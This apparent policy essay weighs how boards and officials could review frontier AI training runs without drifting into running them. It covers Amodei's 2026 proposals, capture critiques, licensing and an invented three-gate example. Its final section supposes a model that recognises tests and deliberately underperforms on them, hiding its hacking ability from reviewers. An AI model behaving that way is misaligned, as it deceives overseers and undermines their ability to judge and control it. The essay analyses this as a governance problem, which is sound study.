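The premise that unclear results lead to more special reviews is plausible only where the reviewers, or an official who usually follows their advice, interpret the results. A board that fears blame will call a review, but a developer in a hurry may decide that no threshold has been crossed.

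### Weak boards, fast models and courts

AI review may prove too weak long before it becomes overbearing. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) examines a system in which a developer must halt unless it can convince outside auditors that a model is safe. Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. The auditors would therefore have to rely on unprincipled judgements, under great pressure to let work continue, and would end up approving dangerous models.

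This is a forecast, and the pauses of 2026 show that developers do sometimes stop, but other evidence supports it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that anyone can specify a risk report that a determined company would find hard to game. Most AI reviewers now seem more likely to be too weak than to run the programmes they review. Weak reviewers could still end up running programmes later, because governments tend to strengthen a board after people have ignored it, as the UK did with its Gateway reviews.

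Models also change much faster than weapons. Google released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks up to 18 November 2026. In Acker's sample, the Secretary or deputy secretary of defense took an average of 45 days just to sign a decision. A board has little time to add many conditions to one model, but it will soon review the developer's next model and can carry its conditions over. Speed also makes it riskier for a developer to argue with reviewers, because it could lose its lead during a four-week dispute.

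Unlike the Army, an AI company can take the government to court. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026, would allow limited court review of emergency restrictions, according to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* by amuse on X. Court review should deter the most arbitrary orders, but it offers less protection against a stream of small requests, and a company that wins after six months may only regain the right to sell an outdated model. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, note that informal negotiation ended the government's restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI that summer.

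Some harms may justify direct intervention because they can't be undone, such as the theft of a model, since nobody can recall the stolen copy. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare the power they want to that of each station at a rocket launch, which can hold the countdown by calling "no-go". The station can stop the launch, but the engineers still repair the rocket. The risk of permanent loss is therefore a good reason to let someone stop a training run quickly, but not to let them choose the repair.

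### Amodei's proposals of November 2026

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlines five principles for AI legislation and rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". The table draws on two summaries: *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) and *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (Hot Air, 2026), a hostile commentary.

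| Proposal | Power it grants |
|---|---|
| Risk assessments when training or internal use begins | Evaluators or regulators receive evidence |
| Mandatory outside testing | Testers gather evidence, and the government can block a release, internal use or a training run |
| Evaluators inside each company, with access roughly like an employee's | Outsiders can watch the work continuously |
| A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next | The law holds back one use of the model, and an agency can lengthen the wait |
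| Required safeguards for models above set levels of capability | An agency sets the standards and blocks models that fall short, even without an imminent danger |

*AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026) calls the blocking powers "something close to a license to train". These powers apply at gates, and none of the five proposals openly gives an outsider operational control. But the scope of the powers has grown quickly. Earlier in 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed letting the government block deployment over four specific risks. The November version adds training runs and other major national security risks. Amodei wants a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions, but that process has yet to be written.

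Advice is most likely to turn into direction through the embedded evaluators. Amodei models their role on that of bank examiners, who work on site. The arrangement also resembles the Pentagon's integrated product teams of 1995, which gave OSD's staff continuous contact with programmes. A researcher may find an evaluator's suggestion hard to refuse if a poor report could block the next training run.

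Evaluators could also see too little or become too lenient. Mowshowitz thinks developers limit evaluators' access partly to protect trade secrets. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. An evaluator paid $200 million a year has an obvious reason to please its client.

The waiting period needs much less judgement, though officials would still have to decide which models are much stronger and which safety work is exempt. Suppose a developer finishes a much stronger model every 120 days. With a 90-day wait, each new model could help with research for only 30 days before its successor was ready. A 60-day wait would leave 60 days, and Anthropic's own 14-day wait would leave 106. An agency that offered not to lengthen the wait in return for a particular safeguard would be directing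 the research.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that regulated companies would shape the rules in their own favour. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) quote his argument that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance while makers of small custom models cannot. A $20 million compliance cost would be 0.2 per cent of a $10 billion development budget but 10 per cent of a $200 million one.

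Amodei replies that the rules would fall entirely or mostly on frontier companies, but that depends on the threshold. Hot Air reproduces a complaint that sample legislation Anthropic circulated in Congress covers models trained with 10²⁵ operations, about 1 per cent of what current frontier models use. If the complaint is accurate, that legislation would reach well beyond the leading companies. The FRONTIER Act would avoid this because it would require continuing assessment by licensed organisations only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

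Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reprints a September post in which Sacks also argued that Anthropic and OpenAI could slow down without anyone's permission. This is true, and Anthropic has since delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. But as Amodei points out, one company that refuses to slow down can still endanger the public. Sacks thinks companies already have good reason to be careful because they could face huge claims for damages. Amodei would keep that liability and add regulation, which is sensible for harms too large for any company to pay for.

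In capture, the companies under review gain influence over the reviewer. This is almost the reverse of drift, but the two could occur together. If most qualified evaluators learned their methods at Anthropic, they might require every other developer to use those methods. Anthropic would then shape its rivals' research through the reviewers. Sacks's doubts about the evaluators' independence therefore have some force, even if Amodei's motives are sincere.

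Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei says nothing about how to control the officials who would have the power to stop training. Representative Greg Casar thinks Amodei's plan is too weak and wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

### Licences for training runs

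*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes introducing approval of frontier training runs in stages. Companies would first notify the government of planned runs. Regulators could later require a risk assessment or a structured argument that a run is acceptably safe, and eventually require their approval before it starts. The paper compares such approval with that already required for rocket launches. Companies plan these runs long in advance, so an early review need not add much delay. But reviewers would have to rely on forecasts because the model would not exist yet.

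*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI licensing modelled on the regulation of aircraft, drugs and nuclear reactors would be constitutional. Aircraft regulators approve a design and then separately approve its manufacture, which is a clear precedent for having two gates. Sacks objects that aircraft and drug regulators take years to approve new products. In remarks quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he predicts a "DMV for AI" (the DMV issues American driving licences) with models waiting in a queue. Amodei also thinks drug approval is too slow, at typically seven or eight years, and wants to speed it up for drugs developed with AI. But *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends regulating AI models themselves like aircraft.

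A licence requirement could also be built into the equipment. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes devices that would carry out a very large training run only with a cryptographic licence, which an authority could grant after an audit and which could expire after a set time. Such devices would make a gate much harder to evade. They would also let the authority stop a run by not renewing its licence, without a written decision that the developer could challenge.

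The supply of assessors could matter as much as the law. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Department of Commerce would license assessors, and GAO would check every year whether there were enough. If only three firms qualified and each had a nine-month waiting list, they could hold back a model without recommending a delay.

### De Mooy's standards

De Mooy accepts that governments may review powerful models before release but wants firm limits on their discretion. The standards respond to Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework that followed it, and they cover four things:

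- **Published thresholds.** A developer should be able to predict before a training run ends whether the model will need a review. Officials can keep the detailed tests secret.
- **Bounded time.** Each review should have a maximum length. If it expires without a decision, the developer may release the model.
- **Legible outcomes.** Officials should choose from a fixed list: proceed, proceed with conditions, limited deployment, a bounded delay for more evidence, or restriction under a named legal power. They should give written reasons.
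- **Accountability.** Developers should be able to appeal to another authority, and the public should receive yearly figures on the number, length and results of reviews.

These standards address many of the Council's failings, especially its missing records and slow signatures. The time limit would also prevent an official from stopping a model by doing nothing. But a developer might supply its evidence late and wait for the deadline, so the time limit should be paused while required documents are missing.

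The standards place no limit on conditions, which were one of the main ways OSD directed programmes. An official could choose "proceed with conditions", publish good reasons and still attach forty instructions. The standards would need another rule limiting what conditions can require and how long they last.

### An illustration: one training run, three gates

This example and its numbers are invented. A developer plans a 100-day training run costing $3 million a day. A named official at a public agency is the decision authority, a five-member board advises, and the developer's head of research has operational control.

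| Gate | Threshold | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | A forecast that the model will complete no more than 4 of 20 simulated break-ins, and proof that its code cannot reach outside networks | 28 days |
| Before internal use | No more than 4 of 20 break-ins in the finished model's test | 14 days |
| Before release | No failures when testers make 600 attempts to misuse the model | 28 days |

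The developer may proceed if time runs out, unless the official signs a single extension of up to 14 days and gives reasons. A model that misses a threshold needs a special review. Each year the agency publishes the number of these reviews, along with who called each one and why, details that the Council's totals did not show.

Before training, the board votes four to one to recommend approval. The dissenting member thinks the forecast relies too much on an older model, and the board attaches that opinion to its two-page recommendation. Another member wants the developer to use a particular isolation program, but the rules don't let the board prescribe methods. Instead, outside testers spend a week trying to get the model's code out of the network and fail, so the developer's own design passes. The official approves the run on the twentieth day and, in response to the dissent, asks for a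 reliable measurement of the model's hacking ability halfway through training.

The finished model completes 3 of 20 break-ins, and the official approves internal use after nine days. A separate 60-day wait applies before the model can help build its successor.

At the release gate, the number of attempts matters as much as the failure rate. A safeguard that fails on average once in 200 attempts has a 61 per cent chance of getting through 100 attempts without failing, but only about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 600. When the safeguards pass, the board agrees unanimously and the official approves the release, the run adds nothing to the yearly count of special reviews.

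### A surprise on day 50

Suppose instead that, at the halfway measurement, the model completes 2 of 20 standard break-ins, well within the threshold. A researcher then disguises similar tasks as ordinary work, and the model completes 11 of 20. It has apparently learned to recognise tests and do worse on them.

When the standard test stops working, no threshold has formally been broken, because the rules name only that test. If the official can't act, training continues based on the failed test. But if any doubt about a test justifies a special review, the board will nearly always have grounds for one. A reasonable compromise would let only the official call such a review and would list these reviews separately in the yearly count.

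The developer also has a strong reason not to report the result. Stopping for a 28-day review would cost $84 million, and a developer that expected this might never run the disguised test. A five-day emergency hold would cost $15 million, so the developer would lose less by reporting the result, but the board would have very little time to understand the problem. An embedded evaluator could report the result even if the developer didn't.

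The time limit also causes trouble, because training would resume on a model that conceals its abilities if the reviewers had not worked out what to do by the deadline. Letting a developer proceed when officials miss a deadline is reasonable for a routine release. If the rule were reversed, the board could stop any run by taking too long. The official could use the 14-day extension and then either end the run under a named legal power or publicly accept the risk. That would at least make someone responsible, although the official may know little more than on the first day.

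The rule against prescribing methods is the hardest to keep. The board could ask the developer to show that test results predict how the model behaves when it doesn't recognise a test. If Cotra and Westover are right about the state of the science, nobody has a settled way to show this. The developer will ask what would be enough, and the board might suggest a month of disguised tests or the removal of certain training data. Since the run can't resume otherwise, the developer effectively has to follow the suggestion.

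The rules could openly allow the official, but not the board, to order a specific method for 30 days, with written reasons. The developer could propose another method at any time. This would still be operational control, but a named person would have chosen it and it would expire. The agency would list each order beside its count of special reviews. One order in a year with 12 training runs would look like an exception, but ten would mean the agency had started designing the runs.
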